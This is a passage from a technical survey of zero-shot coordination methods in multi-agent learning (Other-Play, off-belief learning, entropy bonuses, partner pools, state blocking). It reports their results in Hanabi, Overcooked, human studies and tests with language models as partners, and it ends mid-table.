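This formula relabels only the partner, but it also covers the case in which both designers have random labels. The proof has two steps. First, relabelling both agents in the same way never changes the return, so J(π¹, φ(π²)) equals J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁φ(π²)) for any symmetry φ₁. Second, as φ runs through all the symmetries, φ₁φ also runs through all of them, only in a different order. Averaging over φ₁ as well therefore gives

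$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2\sim\Phi}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1),\phi_2(\pi^2))\right]$$

The right-hand side is the expected cross-play score of two designers who found the same solution but broke its symmetries independently.

In the cat/dog game, half of the relabellings leave a code unchanged and half reverse it, so each code has an Other-Play value of 0.

| Joint policy | With its own partner | With a partner that swaps cat and dog | Other-Play value |
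|---|---|---|---|
| On for cat, off for dog | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| On for dog, off for cat | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Reveal, then guess | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Bail out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained with Other-Play should therefore reveal the animal. They earn 7 with any partner that reached the same solution, which is 3 less than self-play agents earn with their own partners.

Other-Play works with any self-play algorithm. At the start of every training game, the program randomly picks a separate relabelling for each agent and uses it to translate that agent's observations and actions. In Hanabi, one agent might see the red cards as blue while its partner sees them as green. A convention that gives blue hints a special meaning then fails in most training games, so the agents learn to avoid it.

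When Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the self-play method SAD, the average cross-play score in Hanabi rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while the self-play score stayed at about 24. When they added it to SAD+AUX, the cross-play score rose from 17.65 to 22.07. The agents with the simplest networks worked together almost perfectly, while larger networks produced a wider range of strategies and lower scores.

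Some of the remaining failures came from conventions that treat all colours alike. One agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Shuffling the colours doesn't discourage this convention, but a new partner has no way of knowing it. Similarly, most Other-Play agents use hints about a card's number to mean "play this card", while a few use colour hints. In experiments by Hu and colleagues (2021), Other-Play agents scored 22.81 with a partner that preferred number hints, but only 4.05 with partners that had learned to prefer colour hints through a temporary extra reward.

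### When several policies are equally good

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best possible method for designers without shared labels. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which assumes that only one policy, apart from its relabelled versions, maximises the objective. They suggest that the difference of about eight points between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi may come from the failure of this assumption rather than from imperfect training.

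The counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, two agents each pull a lever, earning 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other pulled. Self-play agents agree on a lever in advance and earn 2 over the two rounds. Other-Play agents can't prefer either lever, so in the first round they pull at random, match half the time and earn 0 on average.

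If they matched, they can use this in the second round. Both can pull the same lever again, or both can switch to the other one. Either rule guarantees a second match. If they didn't match, they have to choose at random again, because Treutlein and colleagues also treat swapping the two agents as a symmetry, so neither can be the one that always gives way. The expected return of both rules is

$$0+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

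This is the maximum of the Other-Play objective. But if an agent that repeats meets an agent that switches, they always choose differently after a match, and their expected return is −1/2. If each rule is learned in half of all training runs, the average cross-play score is 0 instead of 1/2.

Other-Play can't prevent this because no relabelling turns "repeat" into "switch". A relabelling applies to the whole game, so an agent that repeats still repeats under new labels. Each kind of agent therefore practises only with relabelled versions of itself.

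The tie depends on having exactly two levers. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes a version with three levers, where each match earns 1. After a match, the two unused levers are indistinguishable, so the agents can be sure of matching again only by repeating their choice. After a mismatch, only one lever is unused, and both can switch to it. Other-Play agents therefore match a third of the time in the first round and always in the second, for an average return of 4/3.

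Treutlein and colleagues break such ties with their shared scoring function. Each designer applies it to several policies trained with Other-Play and picks the one with the highest score. The function must give a policy and its relabelled versions the same score, and no other policy may tie with them for the highest score. In the two-lever game, the function could measure how strongly an agent's second action correlates with its first, which would give "repeat" the highest score.

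This is provably optimal because, without labels, no algorithm's cross-play score can exceed the maximum of J_OP. An algorithm that sometimes produces one policy and sometimes another is equivalent to a single policy that chooses between them at random at the start, and its cross-play score is the Other-Play value of that combined policy. Designers who use tie-breaking reach the maximum because they all keep the same policy, apart from labels. No designer can do better by being the only one to switch algorithms, so the method is also a Nash equilibrium.

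In the experiments, the program removed the labels from each game before a random neural network scored it. Repeating a lever became the sequence 0, 0 and switching levers became 0, 1, whichever lever came first. The agents selected from up to 32 candidate policies came close to the best possible cross-play score.

But a random network may rank "switch" above "repeat" arbitrarily, so designers who share the network have in effect agreed to switch, and zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude such agreements. A less arbitrary rule, such as a preference for simple policies, might be acceptable because people could arrive at it independently.

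In some games, however, even a sensible tie-breaking rule can't help. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game with three levers and three rounds, in which the agents should match on lever 1 or lever 2 in the first two rounds. In the last round, only the first agent's choice matters, and it has to pull lever 3. This duty is unrelated to the earlier rounds, but it makes the agents distinguishable. After a mismatch, an Other-Play policy can therefore assign one agent to switch levers and the other to stay, which earns more than choosing at random. Which agent should switch is still arbitrary, and Treutlein and colleagues think strangers would do better to randomise. No tie-breaking rule can select randomising, because it doesn't maximise the Other-Play objective.

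### Off-belief learning

In the cat/dog game, the right way for Bob to interpret the light depends on Alice's policy, and Alice's best policy depends on how Bob interprets it. Self-play can settle on either code because the two agents adapt to each other. Off-belief learning prevents this by fixing in advance how agents interpret past actions.

1. The designer chooses a base policy π₀, usually one that acts completely at random.
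2. For every history an agent might observe, the method computes a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state. It does so as if π₀ had chosen all past actions.
3. The agent learns which action gives the best return from there, assuming that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on.
4. The designer can then use π₁ as the base policy and repeat the procedure to get π₂, and so on.

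The value of an action a after the history τⁱ is

$$Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[R(s,a)+V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\right]$$

B is the belief based on π₀, and τ is a full history drawn from B, including what the agent couldn't see. V is the expected return under π₁ after the next step. The agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T). When the temperature T is small, it nearly always takes the best action.

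If Alice acted at random, the light would be on equally often for cats and for dogs. Bob therefore learns nothing from it and bails out for 1, because a guess would earn 0 on average. If Alice reveals the animal, Bob sees it regardless of her reason and guesses correctly. Alice's policy accounts for these responses, so she reveals the animal and they earn 7. In the original version of the game, where revealing the animal subtracts 5 from the reward, ten independent runs of off-belief learning all earned the expected 5, both with their own partners and with others.

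The assumption about the partner's future actions matters. In cognitive hierarchies, an older approach, the first-level agent expects its partner to keep acting at random. Alice therefore bails out, because paying to show Bob the animal would be a waste.

Hu and colleagues proved that off-belief learning produces exactly one policy for a given base policy π₀ and temperature T. At the last decision of a game, the belief depends only on π₀ and the reward only on the task, so the policy there is unique. This fixes the values for the decision before it, and so on back to the start. Two designers who agree on π₀ and T therefore get the same policy without needing to know the task's symmetries.

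Level 1 of off-belief learning uses a random base policy, so its agents rely only on grounded information, which is what an action reveals regardless of convention. In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green reveals the card's colour, but reading it as "play this card" requires a convention. Level 1 scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play without such conventions, and more than 60% of its plays were of cards whose colour and number were both known.

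At level 2, an agent interprets its partner's actions as those of a level-1 agent, which tends to make useful moves and share useful facts. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, it probably knows something that makes the move bad. This reasoning brings conventions back, but every run derives them from the same starting point. The cross-play score rose to 23.24 at level 2 and 23.76 at level 4.

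The proof that off-belief learning produces a unique policy requires agents to take turns. If they act simultaneously, as in the corridor, off-belief learning can settle on either convention, as self-play can. A designer can order simultaneous moves and hide the first move from the second player, but the resulting policy may depend on the order chosen.

Off-belief learning also takes a lot of computation. It requires a second neural network to estimate the hidden cards and a simulator that can continue the game from an imagined state. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 240 hours on one graphics processor to train a two-player Hanabi agent to level 6, compared with more than 40 hours for a standard method.

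In practice, independent runs are not identical either. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out that the belief network is trained on games at one level but applied to games at the next, where agents behave differently. They tested this in a harder version of Hanabi designed to worsen the problem. In one setting, the share of steps at which the network produced a possible hand fell to about 83%, but it stayed above 99.5% when they also trained the network on games from the next level.

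### Equivariant networks and learned symmetries

Other-Play encourages agents to respect symmetries but doesn't guarantee it. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built the guarantee into the network. For a network ψ and a group G of relabellings, they compute

$$S(\psi)(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}g^{-1}\,\psi(g\,x)$$

The network ψ processes the observation x under every relabelling g. The program translates each output back to the original labels, and the agent uses their average to choose an action. The resulting policy is equivariant for any ψ, provided that the relabellings form a group.

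This step also works on agents that have already been trained. With only 10 of Hanabi's 120 colour permutations, it improved average cross-play for every type of agent the team tested.

| Agents | Cross-play before | Cross-play after |
|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning (self-play) | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.89 |

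This procedure would leave an equivariant network unchanged, so the gain for the Other-Play agents suggests that they still treated some colours differently after training. The gains are modest, though, and equivariance alone is not enough. If Alice uses a code in the cat/dog game, averaging over the two labellings makes her turn the light on half the time for either animal. This stops her from breaking the symmetry but doesn't teach her to reveal the animal instead.

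Both methods also require the designer to know the symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes a way to learn relabellings from play, and it widens the definition of a symmetry. A relabelling counts as a symmetry if it turns every optimal policy into another optimal policy, even if it changes the task. The formal definition uses the best policies among those that keep trying all actions. Suppose two agents receive a reward of 1 immediately if both choose action A, and the same reward a step later if both choose action B. Swapping A and B changes when the reward arrives, so it is not a symmetry of the task. But both conventions earn the same total reward, and separate training runs may settle on different ones.

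Each designer trains a few self-play policies, searches for relabellings of actions and observations that preserve the policies' returns, and uses these relabellings in Other-Play. In Hanabi, agents that used 11 learned relabellings scored 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents trained by Other-Play with all 120 colour permutations and 4.02 for plain self-play agents. On a layout of the second version of Overcooked, however, average cross-play rose only from 6.74 to 15.8, while self-play fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between self-play and cross-play therefore shrank mostly because agents did worse with their own partners. The method also fails in the two-lever game, because its relabellings can't turn "repeat" into "switch".

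### Rewarding unpredictable behaviour

Forkel and colleagues found that a setting in ordinary training programs can have a similar effect. The programs often give agents a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable their choices are:

$$\text{Ent}(\pi(\cdot\mid\tau))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tau)\log\pi(a\mid\tau)$$

Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. A coefficient α determines the size of the bonus, whose usual purpose is to keep agents exploring. With this bonus, training can come to rest only at policies that satisfy

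$$\pi(a\mid\tau)=\frac{\exp(Q(a\mid\tau)/\alpha)}{\sum_b\exp(Q(b\mid\tau)/\alpha)}$$

where Q is the expected future reward of an action, given how everyone behaves.

In the corridor, let x be the probability that each robot goes right. Going right earns x on average and going left earns 1 − x, so the condition becomes

$$x=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2x-1)/\alpha}}$$

For α = 0.25, this has solutions near x = 0.98 and x = 0.02, the two familiar conventions, and an unstable one at x = 1/2. Once α exceeds 1/2, only x = 1/2 remains. The robots no longer have incompatible conventions, but in this game they also cannot reliably avoid each other.

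The theorem of Forkel and colleagues extends this to every Dec-POMDP with finitely many states, actions and steps. Each such task has a threshold above which training has only one resting point and reaches it from any starting point. The policy there is symmetry-equivariant. Relabelling leaves the task unchanged, so a relabelled resting point is still a resting point, and must therefore be the same one.

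The theorem holds under three conditions:

- **A table instead of a network.** The agent has a separate adjustable number for every action after every possible history. Large tasks have too many histories for this.
- **Exact, continuous training.** The numbers follow the true gradient, the direction of steepest improvement, in infinitely small steps. Real programs take larger steps based on noisy estimates.
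- **A bonus for the current choice only.** The entropy bonus must not reward an agent for reaching situations in which its later choices will be unpredictable. A common variant, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, does reward this.

The last condition matters because the variant can encourage symmetry breaking. Forkel and colleagues describe a game in which two agents earn a reward of 2 by matching on either of two actions and then get an extra round with ten meaningless choices. The extra round offers a lot of entropy, so a larger entropy coefficient gives the agents more reason to settle on one of the two actions.

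An earlier version of the paper also claimed that training with noisy estimates and steps of ordinary size would almost certainly reach the single policy. In an erratum, Forkel and colleagues report a mistake in that part of the proof that they have not been able to fix. They still believe the claim is true, but the theorem now covers only the exact, continuous case.

A policy above the threshold may be close to random and earn very little. To fix this, the agent always takes its most probable action after training. This greedy choice preserves the symmetry, and it can recover good play because the most probable action also has the highest Q.

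In the cat/dog game, for example, at α = 8.3, Bob guesses correctly about 70% of the time after seeing the animal, guesses wrong 6% of the time and otherwise bails out, for an average reward of 6.6. Revealing the animal subtracts 3, so Alice can expect 3.6 from it, compared with 1 from bailing out and even less from using the light. Revealing is therefore her most probable action, and the pair earns the full 7 when both agents act greedily. Forkel and colleagues found this behaviour in agents trained with coefficients of 8.1, 8.3 and 8.5.

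### Entropy and cross-play in Hanabi

Forkel and colleagues tested the idea on Hanabi with independent PPO. The theorem doesn't cover this test because the agents use neural networks. The first column repeats the cross-play scores for the conventional coefficient of 0.01, and the other columns use 0.05, or 0.08 for five players. All scores are for agents that choose actions greedily.

| Players | Cross-play, low coefficient | Cross-play, high coefficient | Self-play, high coefficient |
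|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.48 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.48 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.34 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.32 |

Off-belief learning scored 24.30 with two players, both in the team's own version and in the earlier record by Cui and colleagues. The 0.15 difference is small, and the error estimates come from only four runs per method. But the simpler method at least matched the more elaborate one in about a sixth of the training time. Agents with different coefficients also worked together almost perfectly if both coefficients were high and close together, so designers wouldn't have to agree on an exact value.

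These results also make the gains of other methods harder to interpret. The plain self-play agents in *Expected Return Symmetries* also used independent PPO and scored 4.02 in cross-play, while agents with learned relabellings scored 21.64. The same basic algorithm scored higher than both when it used a higher entropy coefficient and chose actions greedily.

Cross-play also depends on a setting called λ, which controls how far training relies on a network's estimate of future rewards instead of the rewards that actually followed. With the entropy coefficient at 0.05, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.8 reduced average cross-play from 24.48 to 16.18, while self-play stayed at 24.5. Errors in the network's estimates may favour one convention over another and so break the symmetry again. In the same experiment, four runs with the low entropy coefficient of 0.01 and λ = 0.9 averaged 22.78 in cross-play,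 although the main comparison reports 15.45 for what appear to be the same settings. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could be chance with only four runs each.

### Where high entropy fails

If the penalty for revealing the animal is 8 instead of 3, the best symmetry-equivariant policy still reveals it, for a return of 2. But at α = 8.3, Bob's unreliable guesses are worth only 6.6. Revealing would return −1.4, so Alice prefers to bail out for 1, and when she chooses greedily she does so every time. A lower α would make Bob more reliable, but revealing beats bailing out only if α is below about 4, and the agents keep forming private codes until α reaches about 8. Forkel and colleagues found no value of α that produced the best symmetry-equivariant policy.

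A second failure occurs in a three-action game where two agents earn 3 if they match on the first or second action, 2 if they match on the third, and nothing otherwise. The best equivariant policy chooses the third action. At high entropy, however, the partner chooses all three about equally often, so the first two actions have higher expected returns. These two are tied, so agents that choose greedily match only half the time, for an average return of 1.5. The ten-lever game has the same structure, so agents trained this way would ignore the odd lever and match with probability 1/9.

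The methods therefore fail in different games. The table gives the expected return of two agents from separate runs, calculated from each method's definition. For off-belief learning, the agents use a random base policy and a very low temperature, and in the three-action game they choose one after the other without seeing each other's choice.

| Game | Self-play | Other-Play | Off-belief learning, level 1 | High entropy, greedy choice |
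|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat/dog, revealing costs 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Cat/dog, revealing costs 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Three actions worth 3, 3 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Other-Play does best in all three games, but only because the designer supplies the symmetries and none of the games has the kind of tie Treutlein and colleagues found.

In Hanabi and Overcooked, choosing actions greedily restored most of the return that agents lost by acting unpredictably during training. It could not do so in Yokai, because agents trained with a coefficient high enough to close the gap had not learned which actions were good.

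## Training with varied partners, and tests with humans and other algorithms

Other-Play and related methods are meant to make separate training runs arrive at compatible policies. This doesn't help an agent whose partner is a person or comes from an unrelated program. In another family of methods, the designer expects partners to have different habits, so they build a pool of partners and train one agent to do well with all of them. The objective is the same as in ad hoc teamwork, but the designer also has to create the pool.

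### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple version called Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each with a different seed. The runs may settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the agent halfway to its final score, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners of varying skill at no extra training cost.
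3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool.

Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them. Its memory lets it respond differently to different partners within a game. In population play, an older method, all the agents learn together. They get more reward by becoming alike, so the pool loses its variety.

The team tested the method in five Overcooked kitchens with partners that were not in the pool. To see which part of the pool mattered, they also trained agents with only the 32 finished partners. The table shows the average number of meals delivered per game.

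| Test partner | Pool of finished agents only | Pool with all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates human play | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Untrained networks | 1.0 | 8.6 |

Training with 32 expert partners was therefore not enough. When the pool held only fully trained agents, varying their network designs raised the score with the human imitator from 4.7 to 7.0. Varying the designs brought no improvement once the pool also included earlier versions of the agents.

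### Rewarding partners for being different

Different seeds don't guarantee different behaviour, so several methods reward the partners for differing from one another. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), as *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* describes it, trains the pool to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\left(r_t+\alpha\,\text{Ent}(\bar{\pi}(\cdot\mid s_t))\right)\right]$$

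Here r is the task reward, π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies, and α sets the size of the entropy bonus.

If one robot in the corridor always goes left and another always goes right, each is fully predictable, but their average policy chooses each side half the time. Its entropy is therefore log 2, the maximum for two actions. Two robots that both pick a side at random have the same average policy and earn the same bonus, so only the task reward discourages a pool of identical, erratic partners.

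Hui and colleagues use a measure that separates these cases, the mutual information between a partner's identity and its action. For K equally likely partners with the same history τ, it equals

$$I=\text{Ent}(\bar{\pi}(\cdot\mid\tau))-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{Ent}(\pi_i(\cdot\mid\tau))$$

This quantity is log 2 for the two predictable robots and zero for the two random ones. In practice, the training program approximates it by lowering the value each partner assigns to actions the others have chosen.

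The team used this term in Scalable Population Training (ScaPT), where the partners share most of one neural network to save memory. Without the term, the partners soon acted almost identically, and the agent that trained with them did worse with unfamiliar partners. Giving the term ten times the weight that worked added no variety and made the partners play worse.

Hui and colleagues also varied the pool size in five-player Hanabi. The table shows scores with agents trained by ordinary self-play methods. TrajeDi, another diversity method, rewards partners for producing different sequences of play.

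| Partners in the pool | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

All three methods did worse with 15 partners than with eight. The drop may be partly chance, because each result comes from four training runs and has an error margin of between one and two points.

### What a pool can miss

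Possible conventions can quickly outnumber training partners. In a task called Multi-Destination Spread, four agents start in the centre of a grid and earn the most when each stands on a different goal. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals. If each training run settled on one at random, ten runs would cover only about eight of them on average, and a designer would need about 54 runs to expect 90% coverage.

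In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Fictitious Co-Play with ten seeds scored 987 out of a possible 1,000 in self-play on this task, but only 236 in cross-play. Ordinary self-play agents did worse, scoring 77 in cross-play. Strouse and colleagues had themselves warned that complex games might require an unrealistically large pool. The referential game with ten intents and ten symbols has more than 3.6 million codes, so a pool can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

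Even a complete pool of training partners doesn't help if the agent can't find out which convention its current partner follows. In the game of ten equal levers, an agent that has practised with all ten kinds of partner still matches a new partner only a tenth of the time.

### Inferring the partner's type

Repeated play gives an agent a chance to learn. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-round game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob sees the action and either guesses the number or passes. The reward is 1 for a correct guess, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Bob then learns the true number.

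If Bob doesn't know Alice's code, a guess in the first round earns −1/2 on average, so he should pass. But if the code gives every number its own action and all numbers are equally likely, he can expect about 13 correct guesses by remembering which action went with which number. When the team trained a single Bob with a growing pool of Alices, he increasingly failed to learn to adapt this way and instead learned a fixed policy that did tolerably with everyone.

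Their alternative is to train several specialists and choose among them during the game. ("Theory of mind" is a term from psychology for reasoning about what others believe and intend.) For Overcooked, the method works as follows:

1. Train ten pairs of agents with small random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate, so that the pairs develop different ways of working.
2. Sort the pairs into groups that work well together.
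3. Train one specialist to cooperate with each group.
4. Train networks to predict a partner's next high-level action, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. One general network learns from all the groups, and each group also has its own network.
5. During a game, find the group whose network makes predictions closest to those of the general network, and let that group's specialist act. Repeat this at every step.

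The sorting relies on a similarity score for pairs A and B, which is their cross-play score divided by the average of their self-play scores:

$$s(A,B)=\frac{\text{XP}(A,B)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{SP}(A)+\text{SP}(B)\right]}$$

If two pairs score 200 and 100 with their own partners, and the two mixed pairs score 90 and 60, the similarity is the mixed pairs' average divided by the original pairs' average, or 75/150 = 0.5. In one kitchen, this procedure sorted the ten pairs into three groups.

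The general network can identify a partner because it remembers the partner's earlier behaviour, so its predictions move towards those of the matching group as the game goes on. At the start, with no behaviour to judge, the program picks a specialist at random.

The team compared this method with a single agent trained on the whole pool, using ten new partners in seven kitchens. The specialists matched or beat the single agent in six kitchens when agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the hardest kitchen, Counter Circuit, the team varied the pool from 5 to 75 agents, and the specialists gained more from additional partners than the single agent did. Average scores were similar whether the team described a partner's intentions with 44 high-level actions or with only the six basic controls.

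The test partners had new random bonuses but came from the same training procedure as the pool. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can recognise variations on familiar types. Ni and colleagues did not test the method with people. A person may fit none of the groups, and the method would still choose the nearest one.

### Varying the task instead of the partner

Unfamiliar situations, as well as incompatible conventions, can cause poor cross-play. An agent trained in self-play sees only the situations that it and its usual partner create. A new partner may leave a plate in an unusual place or block a doorway, and the agent may not know how to continue. Hayler and colleagues, citing *OvercookedV2*, say that Overcooked requires both coordination and "adequate state coverage", meaning experience of enough of the situations that can arise.

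The results of Strouse and colleagues support this. Agents trained only with experts delivered just one meal when paired with an untrained network. An incompatible convention can't explain that, because an untrained network hasn't learned any convention. Overcooked scores mix the two problems, and these results don't show how much of the usual gap comes from each. In the lever game, by contrast, the situation never changes, so a mismatch can come only from conventions.

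A designer can vary the task if unfamiliar situations are part of the problem. Cross-Environment Cooperation, a method from 2025, trains an agent in self-play across many computer-generated kitchens. A memorised route through one kitchen fails in the next, so training favours general rules for working with others. The agent is also meant to work in kitchens it has never seen, which is a broader goal than that of methods for a single layout.

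*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* changes the task without building new kitchens. It trains partners that lose reward for coming close to a chosen state:

$$\tilde{R}(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-\alpha\sum_{\tilde{s}\in\tilde{S}}\frac{1}{\lVert s'-\tilde{s}\rVert+\epsilon}$$

R is the normal reward, S̃ is the set of blocked states, and α controls the penalty. The small number ε prevents division by zero. In most of the experiments, S̃ contained only one state.

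1. The program draws a blocked state from those the agents have already visited.
2. A partner network learns to do the task while avoiding that state. It receives the blocked state as an input, so a single network can play many different partners.
3. The main agent learns the original task without knowing which state is blocked. Half the time its partner is a copy of itself, and half the time it is the partner network.
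4. The program repeats these steps with a new blocked state.

In Multi-Destination Spread, for example, partners that must avoid one arrangement of agents and goals have to adopt another. In Overcooked, they may have to walk the other way around a counter.

Blocking an essential state, such as the one in which an agent picks up a plate, would produce partners that can't cook. The program therefore estimates the return lost by blocking each state, ΔV, and draws states to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). During training, β rises from 0 to 1. All states are equally likely to be drawn at first, but by the end, a state is drawn about a twentieth as often if blocking it loses 3 points as it would be if blocking it lost nothing. The main agent also learns to predict its partner's next action, and the partners occasionally act at random.

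On Multi-Destination Spread, state blocking scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 236 in cross-play. The next table shows average cross-play scores on four Overcooked layouts, where each delivery earns 20 points.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-Environment Cooperation | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
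| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Cross-Environment Cooperation beat self-play on every layout. It beat Fictitious Co-Play only on Coordination Ring, even though it trained for 3 billion steps and the other three methods trained for 30 million. State blocking needed both of its kinds of training partner. On Counter Circuit, its score fell from 168 to 38 without the partners that avoid blocked states, and to 69 without the copies of the main agent.

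The comparison gives state blocking one advantage, because the team chose its penalty and number of blocked states for each layout by measuring cross-play, the same score that the comparison reports. They also gave Fictitious Co-Play ten seeds instead of the original 32. These choices might affect the exact ranking, but they probably don't account for the largest differences.

### Tests with people

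Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked. Their partners included agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, self-play and population play, and agents trained with a model that imitated human play. Participants delivered the most meals with Fictitious Co-Play agents and preferred them to all the others, although Fictitious Co-Play, unlike the method with the imitation model, used no human data.

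Participants scored equally well with population-play agents and with agents trained on imitated human play, but preferred the latter. Differences in behaviour may explain some of the preferences. People moved rarely, which self-play agents never experience in training. People also used both cooking pots about equally, as Fictitious Co-Play agents did, while the other agents mostly used one.

The state-blocking study tested seven methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and Cross-Environment Cooperation, with 40 participants. Each person played 35 one-minute games without knowing which method had produced their partner. State blocking had the highest score on all five layouts. Its agents also had the fewest collisions with people per delivery and received the best ratings for smooth teamwork.

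These two studies are good evidence that varied training helps with human partners in Overcooked. But both players could see the whole kitchen, so an agent could often adjust by watching where the person went. Hanabi would be a different test, because a person's hint may have a conventional meaning that is not visible in the game.

### Partners from other learning methods

Hui and colleagues also included pool-trained agents in the one-sided Hanabi test that off-belief learning failed. The unfamiliar partners were 40 self-play agents, and the training pools for MEP and ScaPT had five partners each.

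| Training method | Another run of the same method | Self-play partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

The pool-trained agents scored far higher with these partners than off-belief learning agents did, but lower when each was paired with agents trained the same way. Their lead over Other-Play is less certain, because their scores with self-play partners have standard errors of about three points. Some of the 40 partners were easy for nearly every agent and others were hard for all, so choosing different partners could change the averages considerably.

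The state-blocking experiments also paired agents trained by different methods, including ordinary self-play. State blocking had the highest average score with partners from other methods in both Multi-Destination Spread and Overcooked, while most of the other methods did much worse with such partners than with partners trained by the same method.

In larger teams, the number of unfamiliar teammates during training matters too. In three-player Overcooked, Abderezaei and colleagues found that agents trained with one unfamiliar teammate did best when tested with one, and agents trained with two did best when tested with two. A designer who doesn't know how many to expect therefore can't optimise for both cases.

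### Language models as unfamiliar partners

Language models can attempt a new game from a written description, without practising it with anyone. Hayler and colleagues tested how well different models do this in the cat/dog game. In their version, revealing the animal lowers the players' score by 5, so two cautious players can always score 5.

Four models, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, played five games in every pairing. Pairings of different models scored an average of only 2.9. The researchers then told both players, in a short written principle, to avoid arbitrary conventions, including any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. Every pairing then scored exactly 5.

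The principle also stopped models from forming useful conventions. In a ten-round version of the game, players can reveal the answer in early rounds, agree on a code through experience, and then signal without penalty. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 without the principle, but with it they revealed the answer in every round and scored 50.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. Given more time to reason, Claude Opus 5 went from never revealing the animal to revealing it 74% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol went only from 6% to 11%. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9. The smaller models often reasoned their way to the unfounded conclusion that their partner shared a convention with them.

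Words give language models common ground that other agents lack, but it can be unreliable. In one small card game, programs written by different models coordinated almost perfectly by matching letters to numbers in order. In the cat/dog game, some programs used alphabetical order to pair "cat" with "light on", while others treated the light as a 0 or 1 and paired "cat" with "light off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

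Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They compared models with people in games that reward choosing the same obvious option, and found strong coordination in some of them. They also warn against assuming that models and people find the same options obvious.

Models can still fail to coordinate when they're able to talk. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had 32 models solve mazes in which each player saw only about half the squares. The players could discuss the route freely, but nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. In one failed game, a model gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. Stronger models tended to avoid such mistakes by explaining their notation in the first message.

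Another approach is to adapt to how deeply the partner reasons. One player may only predict the other's next move, while another also considers what its partner expects of it. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that language models coordinate worse when their depths of reasoning are mismatched. Its agent estimates the partner's depth during play and adjusts its own.

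Hayler and colleagues found that programs written by models were even more prone to arbitrary conventions than models that chose each move themselves. This seems to conflict with Chirra and colleagues' strong results in Yokai and *OvercookedV2*. Chirra and colleagues let a model test and revise its program, while Hayler and colleagues evaluated programs written in a single attempt. The games and some of the models also differed, so the two studies don't show how much the revision helped.

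### Which strangers each method has handled

The evidence covers different kinds of unfamiliar partner, and success with one kind doesn't imply success with the rest.

| Method | Partners it has handled | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | New seeds, unskilled agents and people in Overcooked | Poor cross-play when a task has many conventions, as in Multi-Destination Spread |
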